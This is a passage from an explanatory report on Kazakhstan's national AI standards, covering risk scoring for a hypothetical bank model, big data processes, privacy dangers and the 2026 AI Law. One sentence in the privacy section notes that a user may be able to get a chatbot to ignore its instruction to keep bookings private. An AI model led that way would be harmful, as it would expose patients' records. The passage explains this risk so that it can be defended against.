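AZSTAND's text describes the catalogue as incomplete but useful for an organisation's first assessment. The omissions matter most for chatbots. None of the seven headings deals specifically with software that invents facts. Dependence on outside companies has no heading either, though it appears in a shorter list of places to look for risk. A clinic that rents a language model from abroad would have to add both risks.

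### Attaching the process to the life cycle

Risk management continues for as long as the AI system exists. An annex to ISO/IEC 23894 maps the risk management steps to the life cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989. This mapping is an example, so an organisation can arrange the work differently.

At inception, the organisation adapts its general criteria to the new system, identifies the sources of risk and draws up a risk treatment plan. During design, development and testing, it repeats the assessment and carries out the plan, so testing has to show whether both the system and the risk treatments work. At deployment, the organisation adjusts the plan to the actual configuration, which may differ from the one the developers used.

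During operation, monitoring can lead the organisation to revise its risk assessment, treatments or criteria. At re-evaluation, it checks whether the list of risk sources is still relevant and complete. Retirement starts a new round, because switching off a system has its own risks, such as AZSTAND's example of losing knowledge that only that system supplied. The governing body is involved at every stage, mainly to re-examine whether the system still serves its objectives and is still feasible.

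During development, the annex has the organisation keep treating risks until they meet the criteria, but also lets it change the criteria in response to what it learns. The organisation can therefore finish by either reducing the risk or relaxing the criteria. It may have a good reason to relax them, such as better information about a harm, or a bad one, such as a project running late and over budget.

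### A loan-scoring model

Suppose a Kazakh bank plans to use a machine-learning model to score applications for consumer loans. The numbers in this example are invented. The board has decided that the model may advise loan officers but may not refuse anyone, and that the bank will not run a system with any risk scored above 10.

The bank's managers rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Many organisations score risks this way, but ISO/IEC 23894 prescribes no formula. The managers base the severity score on the worst effect, whether it falls on the bank, the applicants or society.

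| Risk | Source | Score before (likelihood × severity) | Treatment | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives low scores to rural applicants who would repay | Training data mostly from city customers | 4 × 4 = 16 | Add records of rural borrowers and retrain | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| The model underestimates defaults in a recession | Complex, changing environment | 3 × 5 = 15 | Cap the total amount lent on the model's advice | 3 × 3 = 9 |
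| Loan officers follow the score without checking it | Level of automation | 4 × 3 = 12 | Officers record their own view before they see the score | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Retraining makes an unfair score less likely, but an applicant who still receives one loses as much as before, so the severity stays at 4. The lending cap limits what the bank would lose in a recession but cannot prevent one.

The bank should also check that the treatments worked before it relies on the new risk scores. This is difficult for the first risk, because the bank can't see whether the people it turned down would have repaid. It could lend small amounts to a sample of rural applicants with low credit scores and see how many repay. Without such a test, the fall in likelihood from 4 to 2 would be based mostly on the managers' opinion of their own work.

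All three risks now score below 10, so the model goes into service. That result depends on the board's limit, as the next table shows. A risk fails if its score is above the limit.

| Limit the bank chooses | Model before treatment | Model after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | All three risks fail | Two fail |
| 8 | All three fail | One fails |
| 10 | All three fail | None fail |
| 12 | Two fail | None fail |
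| 16 | None fail | None fail |

The applicants, data and software are the same in every row. With a limit of 16, the bank could have launched the original model without any treatment, but with a limit of 6 it would have to keep working on the treated model or abandon it.

Other choices affect the result as much as the limit does. The bank loses only some interest when it wrongly refuses a rural applicant, so the managers might rate the severity for the bank as 2. If they had counted only effects on the bank, the first risk would have scored 4 × 2 = 8 and needed no treatment. The advice to assess effects on individuals separately from effects on the business helps by making the harm to applicants visible, but the bank still decides how to combine the ratings.

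The scores are also sensitive to small errors. If the managers have underestimated the likelihood of the rural or the recession risk by one point, its score after treatment is 12 and the model fails. Nobody can predict recessions accurately enough to rule out such an error. AZSTAND's caution about likelihood applies here, and the bank would do well to record a range, such as 9 to 12, instead of a single number.

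### Why there is no pass mark

Neither standard sets an acceptable level of risk or a test that a model must pass. ISO does not directly defend this choice, but its description of the scope comes close. ISO (2023) states that an organisation can customise ISO/IEC 23894 to its own circumstances, whatever they are. This reflects the principle in ISO 31000 that risk management should be proportionate to an organisation's context and objectives.

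A single limit would be hard to write. An error rate of 2% might be excellent for film recommendations and unacceptable for drug doses. Even within banking, the harm from a wrong decision depends on the size of the loan and whether the applicant can borrow elsewhere. AI also changes quickly, so a fixed test could be out of date before a national standards body had finished translating it. AZSTAND's text describes the robustness of neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, as an open research question, with limits on what testing can show.

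For AI in machinery, vehicles and medical devices, AZSTAND's guide also leaves some of this work to other standards, and refers readers to the safety standards for those fields. This is reasonable where such standards exist, because the people who write them know what the product does and whom it can hurt, so they are better placed to set limits. For many uses of AI, including chatbots and the scoring of job applicants, such standards may not exist or may not cover AI, and the organisation then has only its own criteria.

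The main objection is that the bank sets the limit, scores the risks, judges its own treatments and earns the profit, while rejected applicants bear much of the harm. ISO/IEC 23894 encourages the bank to consult these applicants, who can help define what counts as fair, but it does not give them a vote. Two banks could use the same model, follow the same guidance and reach opposite decisions about launching it.

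The objection is stronger against what companies may claim than against the standard itself. If a bank said it followed ISO/IEC 23894, that would mean it had looked for risks, assessed them and kept records. A customer could easily take the claim to mean that the bank's model is accurate or fair, which it would not show. A government that promotes the standards as a source of trust should make this distinction clear.

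The process still has some value without a pass mark, because a bank that follows it has to write down its limit, scores and reasons, which a regulator or court can then examine. Dated records would also show whether managers raised the limit from 10 to 12 shortly before launch. But the guidance does not require the bank to publish any of this, so an outsider may see only the final claim.

A regulator, a sector standard or a large customer can set the missing limits. For the loan model, a regulator might set a maximum gap between the rates at which the bank rejects rural and urban applicants who would have repaid, and specify how to measure it. A company buying AI can use its contract to ask for the supplier's risk criteria along with the results, and to set a minimum score on tests using the company's own data.

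## What do they ask for data analysis and user privacy?

Two of the announced subjects, big data analysis and the protection of user privacy, concern the data behind an AI system. ISO/IEC 24668, which ISO published in November 2022, is the most likely source for the big data subject, but that link has not been confirmed. The source of the privacy passage is harder to identify.

### Nineteen processes for big data

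ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Process management framework for big data analytics* (2022) covers how to organise data analysis across a whole company or agency, but does not teach statistical methods. It defines big data as extensive data sets whose volume, variety and speed or variability require scalable technology. A supermarket chain that forecasts demand from millions of till receipts would be a typical user.

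The framework has nineteen processes in five groups, each with a purpose and a list of observable outcomes. The last column of the table summarizes those outcomes. The inputs are examples for the supermarket chain, not the standard's own wording.

| Group | Process | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Analytics policy | Company strategy, market conditions | Objectives and a roadmap |
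| Organisation | Decision rights | List of managers and specialists | Named roles, duties and successors |
| Organisation | Alignment with objectives | Departments' targets | Projects tied to those targets |
| Organisation | Change management | Progress reports, staff concerns | Progress reviews, training sessions |
| Organisation | Data-driven culture | Performance figures | Metrics, pilot projects, rewards for successes |
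| Skills | Workforce planning | Forecast of future projects | Recruits and succession plans |
| Skills | Capability development | Known gaps in skills | Better-trained staff, evaluated results |
| Skills | Functional knowledge | Store managers who know the trade | Wider participation, new ideas |
| Skills | Capability renewal | Economic and technology trends | New technology, learning networks |
| Data | Data identification | Tills, loyalty cards, suppliers' files | Collected data, with a record of sources and owners |
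| Data | Data quality | Records with errors and gaps | Accurate, complete, consistent data |
| Data | Data governance | Disputes over who may correct data | A governing council, data stewards, update rules |
| Data | Big data infrastructure | Storage and processing needs | A working system that complies with security and privacy rules |
| Analytics | Activity definition | Ideas from departments | Projects in order of priority |
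| Analytics | Analytics practices | Available methods and tools | Guidelines for choosing among them |
| Analytics | Success criteria | Current forecasting errors | A baseline, targets, a measure of accuracy |
| Analytics | Risk identification | Planned uses of the results | Known limits and bias, criteria for oversight |
| Technology | Data integration | Separate sales, customer and staff systems | One company-wide data warehouse |
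| Technology | Systems integration | Data suppliers and users | Secure connections, access rights, import and export |

If the chain wants to forecast bread sales, it first chooses this project over others and records how wrong its current forecasts are. Staff then list the data they need, with the source, units and owner of each item, and correct errors in the data. After a pilot shows that the target is realistic, engineers connect the forecast to the ordering system.

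In the section on governance, ISO/IEC advises organisations to choose as data owners the people who can answer questions about the data and judge whether they are valid. For till receipts, that may be the sales department rather than the IT department, which many organisations put in charge of data because it owns the machines. "Owner" here means a responsible employee, so choosing one does not affect the rights of the customers whose purchases the receipts record.

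None of the nineteen processes is compulsory, but it is easier to check whether an organisation follows ISO/IEC 24668 than the guidance on risk, because the standard includes a model for assessing the processes. An assessor looks at documented evidence and rates the organisation's capability in each process from 0 to 5. A high rating would show that the chain manages its data consistently, but not that its forecasts are right or that it had permission to keep the data.

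The framework covers privacy only briefly. Compliance with "security and privacy" is one of five outcomes of the infrastructure process, and systems integration includes managing access rights. The risk identification process covers bias, transparency, trustworthiness and oversight of decisions, but has no outcome for privacy.

Some of the other processes could make a privacy problem worse. Data identification includes looking for new sources, and data integration can combine customer, sales and staff records in one warehouse. Both help analysts, but a thief who gets into the warehouse can find all of those records. A company that follows ISO/IEC 24668 should therefore add its own rule against collecting or combining certain data.

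### The unnamed privacy standard

The Government of Kazakhstan says one of the seven standards "specifically notes" the need to protect user privacy, which it says means keeping data secure in training and operation, preventing unauthorised access and making sure that AI does not accidentally disclose personal information. Kazinform described ISO/IEC 5339 and then immediately attributed the same three points to "another standard". If that wording is accurate, the privacy passage is not in ISO/IEC 5339.

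ISO/IEC 5339 deals with privacy mostly through questions for different groups to ask. It recommends that producers ask what the security, confidentiality and privacy considerations are and how they are addressing them. Data providers should ask how they secure the data they collect, and the community should ask what the privacy concerns are. The guidance contains no instruction to stop a model from disclosing personal details.

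Buyers should also ask whether data from an application's use go back into the model for further learning. An annex gives the example of a chatbot from the company LivePerson. The client collects transcripts of conversations, and data from them are used to improve the model. The annex notes that some regions require the protection of customer data, but does not explain how to protect them.

The other candidates fit only partly. ISO/IEC 24668 includes access rights and compliance with privacy rules, but its processes do not cover accidental disclosure by a model. ISO/IEC 23894 lists privacy among the objectives that AI can threaten. A third possibility is ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 report on trustworthiness. ISO/IEC 5339 takes several definitions from it, but the announcement does not list trustworthiness as a subject.

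It is also unclear whether the standard sets requirements or only describes needs. Neither official account mentions a specific measure, test or limit on leaks. Until the Committee publishes the standard's number, a company cannot treat the ministry's three points as a checklist taken from the standard.

### How personal data escape

The ministry's points correspond to three technical dangers, which the clinic with the booking chatbot could face all at once.

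The simplest privacy risk is a breach of stored training data. The Astana software company might keep a file of patients' messages to improve the chatbot. Developers often make more copies than they intend to, such as a cleaned version, a labelled version, a test set and several backups. An intruder who copies any of them can read the messages without using the chatbot.

A poorly protected service can also expose patients' records to strangers. Suppose the chatbot fetches appointments from the clinic's database by booking number. If the database returns any booking without checking who is asking, a stranger can enter one number after another and read other people's appointments. Instructing the chatbot to keep bookings private is weak protection, because a user may be able to get the model to ignore the instruction. The clinic's server should confirm the patient's identity first and give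 the model only that patient's records.

The third danger is memorisation. Training repeatedly adjusts a language model so that it gives a higher probability to the next piece of text in its training data. Learning grammar and common facts helps the model predict ordinary sentences, but a telephone number follows no such pattern, so the model can predict it well only by memorising it. This is more likely when the number is repeated, for example when a patient's number appears at the end of every message.

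Someone who types the words that came before the number may then get the number back. If seven digits are unknown, a random guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 90% will produce all seven about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). It can do this even if it performs well on new messages, so a good test score does not rule out memorisation.

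Developers can test whether a model memorises its training data by planting invented records in it. They might add a hundred fictitious patients with random telephone numbers and keep another hundred out. If the trained model gives the planted numbers much higher probabilities than the ones left out, it has memorised some of them. The clinic could ask the Astana company for such a test if the company trains or adapts the model on patients' messages.

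Deleting a patient's message from the files does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Retraining without the message is the most reliable remedy, but it is expensive for a large model, so it is important to decide what goes into the training data before training starts.

### Matching measures to dangers

No single measure covers all three dangers. The last column of the table shows whether the processes in ISO/IEC 24668 or the questions in ISO/IEC 5339 include each measure.

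| Measure | Stolen training data | Poorly protected service | Memorisation | In the two standards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to reach | Leaves less to memorise | Partly: ISO/IEC 5339 asks why specific data are needed |
| Access control | Keeps out many intruders | Main defence | Limits only who can question the model | Yes, in ISO/IEC 24668 |
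| Removal of identifiers | Makes stolen records harder to link to people | Helps where the service can work without names | Helps if done before training | No |
| Output filtering | No effect | Catches some leaks | Catches some leaks | No |
| Differential privacy | No effect on the original files | No effect on live records | Limits what the model can reveal about one person | No |

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a task needs. The chatbot needs a patient's name and preferred time to make a booking, but the training file may need neither. Removing identifiers means deleting names, telephone numbers and identity numbers, but the remaining text can still reveal who someone is. For example, a message about the only pregnant teacher in a small village identifies her.

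An output filter checks each reply before the patient sees it. It can easily block a twelve-digit identity number but may miss the same number written out in words. The filter must also let through the clinic's phone number, so someone has to maintain a list of exceptions.

Differential privacy is the only measure in the table with a mathematical guarantee. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's records, and a training method M that includes some randomness. The method is differentially private, with a privacy parameter ε, if for every set S of possible models

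P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. If ε is small, the finished model is almost equally likely with or without that patient's records. At ε = 0.1, the records can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. The factor rises to about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, which is a very weak guarantee. If a supplier advertises differential privacy without giving its ε, the clinic can't tell how strong the protection is.

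In practice, developers limit how much each training example can change the model, then add random noise. They usually accept a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. They also have to decide whether the guarantee protects a single message or all of a patient's messages, since one patient may have sent fifty. The noise makes the model less accurate, often most for groups with little data. If only a few of the clinic's patients write in Kazakh, the chatbot might serve them worse.

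Only the organisation that trains a model can use differential privacy or remove identifiers from the training data. The company abroad does this training for the chatbot's underlying language model. The clinic can control access to its own database, limit what it sends and filter replies, but it depends on its suppliers for the other protections.

### Encryption and security testing

The four security standards that the Committee approved in 2025 cover the systems that AI applications run on. The government presents them as protection for data and state information systems and does not connect them to the AI standards.

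ST RK 1073-2025 replaces a 2007 edition and sets requirements for encryption tools throughout their life cycle. ST RK 4009-2025 specifies a symmetric block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks and uses the same secret key to decrypt them. If the Astana company encrypts its training files and keeps the key elsewhere, a stolen disk is of little use to the thief.

The other two are parts of ISO/IEC 15408, an international standard for evaluating IT security. Part 4 is a framework for specifying how evaluators should do their work, and part 5 contains predefined packages of security requirements. An evaluator could use them to examine the clinic's booking database or the software that controls access to it.

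These standards help most with the first two dangers. Encryption does little about memorisation, because the model has to be trained on decrypted data and can output a memorised telephone number as ordinary text. Encryption also fails when a badly designed service decrypts a record for the wrong person. The clinic would need both the security standards and separate tests of the model.

### Article 10 and the personal data law

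When Kazinform reported on the seven standards in October 2025, Kazakhstan already had a personal data law, but the president had not yet signed the AI Law. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026) write in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* that the AI Law took effect on 18 January 2026. They add that the country's courts have a well-developed practice on personal data breaches and often hold companies liable. A clinic that leaked patients' messages would therefore have faced legal risk even without an AI standard.

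Article 10 of the AI Law permits the use of AI only if it complies with data protection and privacy requirements. The law prohibits the "unauthorized collection, storage, and dissemination of personal data". Organisations must protect the personal data that their AI systems process and take measures to prevent third parties from accessing it. They must also use lawfully obtained, high-quality and representative data sets.

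Article 10 covers most of what the ministry attributes to the unnamed standard. Both include secure data and protection against unauthorised access. Article 10 does not explicitly mention accidental disclosure by a model, but a chatbot that gives one patient's telephone number to another has probably disseminated it without authority. The standard describes this danger more clearly, which may prompt a company to test for it.

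Other provisions go further than the ministry's summary. Article 16 gives users the right to protect their personal data and to ask which data a decision was based on, within the limits of the user agreement and the law. Article 17 bans systems that can collect or process personal data unlawfully. Owners of data libraries, the law's term for data sets suitable for training, must comply with personal data legislation, and auditors of AI systems must assess whether those libraries were used lawfully.

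The requirement for representative data can conflict with data minimisation. To check that the chatbot works equally well for rural patients, the clinic needs to know which patients live in villages, although it does not need this to book an appointment. Article 10 does not explain how to balance the two aims. The clinic could keep place of residence in a separate test file that few people are allowed to open, and leave it out of training.

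A companion act to the AI Law, No. 231-VIII of the same date, amends the personal data legislation among other laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Khamidullina and Greshnikov describe two new prohibitions. An organisation may not use automated processing to change people's legal rights without their explicit consent. It also may not build or expand a database by indiscriminately extracting personal data from public sources.

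The second prohibition affects anyone training a Kazakh language model, because developers commonly gather text by copying large numbers of web pages, which contain names, addresses and telephone numbers. A Kazakh developer now has to choose sources more carefully or remove personal data during collection, and a lawyer should check whether removal is enough. Either method would also reduce the model's memorisation of personal data. The clinic's foreign supplier may have trained its model on such pages before the ban, and it is unclear how Kazakhstan could enforce the rule abroad.

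Sending patients' messages to that supplier is a more immediate problem. Khamidullina and Greshnikov report tighter limits on transferring personal data to third parties, including foreign platforms, without proper consent. Article 17 also directs organisations to use "local" systems for data to which the law restricts access. The owner or operator trains and runs a local system on its own infrastructure, without a connection to public networks. Before signing the contract, the clinic should find out whether patients' messages count as restricted data. If they do, it may have to give up the rented model, however well it follows the standards.

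## Does anyone have to follow the standards?

The standards are voluntary unless a legal act, a contract or a company's own claims make them compulsory. Article 26 of Kazakhstan's Law on Standardization lets organisations choose whether to apply a national standard, except where legislation provides otherwise. The AI Law cites no national or ISO standard, so a company could meet its duties under that law without using ST RK ISO/IEC 5339. But the AI Law does require owners of AI systems to manage the risks, and the standards are one source of advice on how to do that.

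### How a voluntary standard can become binding

Legislation can make a standard compulsory by referring to it. For example, a health regulation might require clinics to manage the risks of diagnostic software in line with the Kazakh edition of ISO/IEC 23894, if there is one. Article 26 allows this for national standards and for interstate standards, which the standards council of the Commonwealth of Independent States adopts. It does not mention international standards, and it bars legal acts from citing standards written by companies or industry associations. Giving an ISO/IEC text an ST RK number therefore makes it much easier to turn into a legal obligation, even though the standard remains voluntary until legislation refers to it.

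KazStandard's website lists a "Register of Standards Included in Legal Acts", which should include any of the seven AI standards that a legal act refers to. It is unconfirmed whether the register contains any of them. A company can search for ST RK ISO/IEC 5339 by number but would have to look for the other six by title.

Requiring organisations to follow a guidance standard would be a weak obligation. ISO/IEC 23894 sets no minimum level to meet, so a clinic could comply even if it set itself very lax risk criteria.

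Public procurement can have a similar effect without new legislation. If a ministry makes a standard a condition of a tender, any company that wants the contract has to meet it. Such a condition could reach many suppliers because the government is bringing its software together. According to primeminister.kz's *Kazakhstan is Forming the Technological Foundation of the Digital Economy*, 108 information systems of central government agencies are due to move by the end of 2027, as part of the launch of a common platform called QazTech. A moratorium already prevents development outside the platform. The government's account does not mention AI standards among the platform's conditions, but adding them would affect more suppliers than setting them one tender at a time.

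Private buyers can do the same by contract. A clause that says only "the supplier shall follow ISO/IEC 23894" could lead to a dispute about what the supplier promised. The clinic with the booking chatbot would do better to ask for specific items, such as an updated risk assessment every six months and a list of the risks the supplier has accepted. If the parties disagree about what a national standard means, its developers are responsible for explaining it under Article 30-1 of the Law on Standardization.

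A company can also bind itself to a standard without meaning to. Under Article 26, a standard's requirements become compulsory for a company that voluntarily declares that its product conforms to the standard, names the standard on a label or in operating instructions, or obtains voluntary certification. If the Astana software company writes "conforms to ST RK ISO/IEC 5339" in the chatbot's manual, it must then follow that standard, even if it had no duty to do so before.

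It is harder to say what that duty would be, because ISO/IEC 5339 recommends questions and contains no requirements in the strict sense. A court could decide that the company has to show its answers, or that there is nothing to enforce. The company can avoid the problem by describing what it did, for example that it answered the standard's questions for producers on a certain date and will show the answers to customers.

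### What the AI Law requires

Article 17 of Kazakhstan's AI Law divides AI systems into three risk levels. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from the law.

| Level | What could happen if the system fails or stops | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Minimal effect on users | Film recommendations on a streaming site |
| Medium | Users work less effectively, or suffer moral harm or material damage | The clinic's booking chatbot |
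| High | A social or man-made emergency, or significant harm to defence, security, the economy, infrastructure, users or people's lives | Software that balances the national power grid |

The owner or holder of the system chooses the level, following the state's rules for classifying information technology objects. The AI Law does not require the ministry to approve that choice in advance. An owner may prefer a lower level because it requires less paperwork, and outsiders may learn of a wrong choice only after something goes wrong.

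The definitions also depend on "disruption or termination", which fits some harms badly. If the bank's loan-scoring model stopped for a day, loan officers would go back to their old methods and little harm would result. The greater danger is that the model runs without interruption but wrongly gives rural applicants low scores. A regulator could treat biased scores as a form of disruption, but an owner could reasonably read the text to mean only breakdowns. ISO/IEC 23894 is better here because it has the organisation examine the effects of the system's use as well as its failure.

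The law's main duties apply to owners of AI systems at every risk level, even the owner of a film recommender. EY (2025) describes the law's classification as a risk-based approach, which usually means that riskier systems carry heavier duties, but here the level changes only some of the duties. It affects how much documentation an owner has to keep. High-risk systems that belong to critical infrastructure, or that create state electronic information resources, must also meet the information security requirements for state systems. Sector agencies may put high-risk systems on public lists of trusted systems if their owners apply.

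Article 15 contains most of those duties. Owners and holders must:

- manage the system's risks
- keep the system secure and reliable, which includes preventing unauthorised access and failures
- maintain documentation according to a list that the ministry approves
- help users with questions about how the system works
- let users read the user agreement before they start

To manage risk under Article 18, the owner or holder must identify and analyse the known and predictable risks of using the system for its intended purpose, then assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. For the chatbot, such misuse would include a patient asking for a diagnosis although the clinic has told patients not to. The owner must then take measures against these risks and update this work at least once a year for as long as the system exists.

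The AI Law requires risk measures to be "designed to prevent and eliminate identified risks". Article 11 also calls for safety requirements that exclude the possibility of unforeseen consequences or abuse, which no developer of a large language model could promise. ISO/IEC 23894 is more lenient, and the bank in the earlier example kept a recession risk of 9 when it launched its model. That may have broken the AI Law if the law is read literally. A regulator will more likely ask whether the measures were reasonable, because a literal reading would rule out most useful AI, but the text does not guarantee this.

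Owners must also tell people when AI produces goods or provides a service. Article 21 permits the distribution of synthetic images, video, audio and text only with a machine-readable mark and a warning that users can easily notice. The law's definition of synthetic results covers material that imitates a person's appearance, voice or behaviour, or shows events that did not happen. A made-up video of a doctor recommending the clinic would need both the mark and the warning, but an ordinary reply about opening hours would probably need neither.

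### Prohibited systems

Some systems are illegal however well their owners manage the risks. Article 17 prohibits anyone from creating or operating in Kazakhstan an AI system that can do any of the following:

- manipulate people in ways that limit their ability to make informed decisions, or push them into harmful ones
- exploit a person's age, disability, social status or other vulnerability to cause harm
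- score people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics, unless a law allows it
- collect or process personal data unlawfully
- classify people by biometric data, such as facial features, in order to discriminate against them
- detect a person's emotions without consent, unless a law allows it
- create and distribute results that other laws prohibit

The ban covers systems with these "functional capabilities", so an owner may be violating it even if nobody has used the capability. This is a problem for general-purpose models, because a model that can discuss a photograph may also be able to guess the mood of the person in it. The law does not specify whether blocking such requests is enough. If an owner discovers a risk of one of these prohibited uses, Article 18 requires immediate action, which can include suspending or shutting down the system.

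### Supervision and penalties

The AI Law gives control and supervision to an "authorised body", the central state body responsible for AI. Kazakhstan now has a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. The trade ministry, whose Committee approves the standards, has no special role under the AI Law. Officials checking companies under the AI Law would therefore come from a different ministry from the one that issued the standards, and would check compliance with the law, not the standards.

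The AI Law sets no fines. Article 30 leaves liability for violations to other laws, and Article 24 leaves claims for damage to the Civil Code. Legalmax's *The New Artificial Intelligence Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan* notes that the law is the country's first to regulate expressly who is liable for the results of AI systems. But a company that wants to know the possible penalty for a missing risk assessment has to consult the legislation on administrative offences.

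### The duties and the standards side by side

The next table compares the AI Law with the standards mentioned so far. The entries for ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 24668 depend on the inferred matches.

| Matter | AI Law | Standards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and treating risks | Required for the system's whole life (Article 18) | ISO/IEC 23894 describes the process in detail | The standard explains how to meet the duty |
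| Updating the assessment | At least once a year (Article 18) | ISO/IEC 23894 advises monitoring but sets no interval | The law goes further |
| Risk level | Minimal, medium or high (Article 17) | Each organisation sets its own criteria | The owner needs the law's levels as well as its own |
| Documentation | Required, from the ministry's list (Article 15) | ISO/IEC 23894 suggests what risk records should contain | The standard helps with part of the duty |
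| Security | Protection from intruders and failures (Article 15) | ISO/IEC 24668 covers access rights; ISO/IEC 5339 asks what the security considerations are | The standards help a little |
| User support | Required (Article 15) | ISO/IEC 5339 asks who the users are | The law goes further |
| Manipulation, social scoring and similar uses | Prohibited (Article 17) | ISO/IEC 23894 treats harm to people as a risk to assess | The law goes further |
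| Marking synthetic content | Required (Article 21) | ISO/IEC 23894 lists poor transparency as a source of risk | The law goes further |
| Highest acceptable rate of errors | No figure | No figure | Neither gives an answer |
| Information that a foreign model maker owes a local buyer | Only a general rule that responsibility follows each party's role | ISO/IEC 5339 asks where developers and data are | Neither gives an answer |

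The standards are most useful for risk management, which the law outlines in a few lines and ISO/IEC 23894 explains step by step. A company could follow the standard's process, add foreseeable misuse to the risks it examines, and schedule the yearly update. It would still have to handle the prohibitions separately, because a company that only weighs risks against benefits might decide that the benefits of covert emotion detection justify the risks.

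The two blank areas at the bottom matter most to people affected by a system's decisions. Neither text sets a maximum error rate, so an applicant whom the bank refuses cannot argue that the model has exceeded it. The ministry approves the documentation list, so it could fill some gaps through secondary rules. If the list included test results, buyers and inspectors could at least see how often a system goes wrong.

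### Does following a standard protect a company?

The AI Law does not exempt companies that follow a national standard. Under Article 21, owners and holders are responsible for making sure that a system's results comply with the law, even if they used a recommended process. If the clinic's chatbot gives one patient another patient's telephone number, having followed ISO/IEC 5339 does not excuse the clinic.

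Kazakh law gives standards a stronger role under technical regulations, the binding rules for products. Article 26 of the Law on Standardization describes "interrelated" standards, which help a manufacturer meet a technical regulation. A manufacturer may use another method without breaking the regulation, but assessors must then judge the product through a risk analysis, so using the standards is an easier way to show compliance. The AI Law is a statute, not a technical regulation, and it creates no such arrangement for AI.

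Following a standard could still help the bank in a dispute where liability depends on fault, because the bank could use dated risk assessments, test results and minutes to argue that it took reasonable care. Where the law imposes liability regardless of fault, these records would do little to prevent an order to pay. They could even hurt the bank if, for example, a risk register showed that managers knew about the unfair scores, rated the risk 16 out of 25 and launched anyway. The AI Law still requires documentation, so a bank that writes down a serious risk should also write down what it did about it.

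### Laws and plans since the announcement

Kazakhstan passed a lot of digital legislation after the trade ministry announced the standards. *The Year Of Digitalisation And AI In Kazakhstan* (Benjamin, 2026) notes that the president declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence. So far, none of the later documents is confirmed to have given the seven standards legal force.

The most important law is the Digital Code, which the Republic of Kazakhstan (2026) adopted on 9 January. It regulates how people create, store, transfer and use digital data and "digital objects". It took effect on 12 July 2026 and covers the use of AI, according to Moore Kazakhstan's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan*. Citizens can now ask an organisation to delete or anonymise their data or to restrict its processing.

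It is unclear whether the Digital Code refers to any of the seven standards. A search of the Code would need to cover general phrases such as "national standards" as well as ST RK numbers, because a general reference could be enough to create a duty. The Code may also be the reason for the June 2026 amendments to the AI Law. Both amended provisions use the term "information technology object", while the Code uses "digital object", so the amendments may do little more than match the AI Law's terminology to the Code's.

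The *Digital Qazaqstan* strategy is unlikely to make the AI standards binding. President Tokayev approved it on 9 June 2026 by Decree No. 1311, which *Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* (2026) published the next day. The decree gives the government and other state bodies three months to prepare an action plan and makes their heads personally responsible for the targets. Because these orders are addressed to officials, even a favourable mention of the standards in the strategy would be a poor basis for requiring private companies to follow them.

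The official summary of the strategy, gov.kz's *Kazakhstan has adopted the National Strategy "Digital Qazaqstan" until 2029*, mentions standards for smart cities and encryption but not the seven AI standards, although the strategy is meant to spread AI through every major industry. The government approved the action plan in August, according to Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan approves Digital Qazaqstan action plan through 2029 with AI push* (2026). The summary in primeminister.kz's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029* also omits the AI standards. It describes plans for wider use of AI in clinical decisions and fewer physical inspections of low-risk small businesses. Both changes would make an agreed way of judging AI risk more useful.

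The "rules" for AI in production reported in an October 2026 newspaper article, *В Казахстане утвердили правила применения ИИ на производстве* (Slegina, 2026), are a declaration on labour relations. Representatives of the state, employers and trade unions signed it at a forum in Astana. They agreed that people should keep the final say over decisions that affect workers and that employers should retrain staff early. The headline suggests that the rules are binding, but the article mentions no national standards and no penalties. A factory that uses AI to inspect welds would find little in the declaration about how to test the software, but the declaration is relevant to a factory that uses AI to choose whom to dismiss.

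### Should the standards be binding?

Kazakhstan's experience with goods provides one argument for voluntary standards. The *Kazakhstan Country Commercial Guide*, a US government handbook for exporters, says that earlier legislation prescribed even the shapes and colours of products. Making quality standards voluntary was meant to free manufacturers from such outdated requirements, while technical regulations continued to protect life and health. AI standards can become outdated faster than those requirements did. For example, a law that imposed the 2022 vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989 would have left companies without an agreed term for a prompt.

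Cost is another reason for caution. If ISO/IEC 23894 were compulsory, people would probably have to pay to read a rule they must obey, and they would need to buy ISO 31000 as well. The expense might matter to a two-person start-up, even though a large bank would hardly notice it.

The case for binding standards is that a careless bank may ignore ISO/IEC 23894, even if a careful one follows it voluntarily. The AI Law already requires both banks to manage risk, but its outline is short enough that a bank could comply with little effort. If the method were compulsory, an inspector could ask both banks for the same records and compare them.

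Some specialists want more national control over AI safety in general. In *Ak Zhaiyk*'s *Эксперт объяснил, зачем Казахстану собственные правила безопасности ИИ* (2026), an expert argues that Kazakhstan should build its own expertise and help shape international safety standards so that it can assess risks, supervise AI effectively and enter foreign markets. That is a reason to have people who understand the standards and to send them to the committees that write them, but it is not by itself a reason for the government to force companies to use the seven it has.

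Making all seven standards compulsory would probably achieve little, because the ones that can be confidently identified mostly give definitions and advice. The system used for technical regulations is a better model. The state could set a binding result for a particular use, such as loan scoring, and list a standard as one accepted way to reach it. A company could use a different method if it could show that the method worked.

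## How could a company prove that it follows them?

For now, a company's best proof is its own records, such as dated answers to the questions in ISO/IEC 5339. The trade ministry has suggested certification, but the standards most likely to be among the seven contain definitions and advice, so an auditor could not certify a company against them. A company can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a separate international standard for managing AI. The owner of a high-risk AI system can also pay for an audit and apply to join a government list of trusted systems. Neither the certificate nor a place on the list would prove that the company follows the seven standards.

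### What a certificate needs

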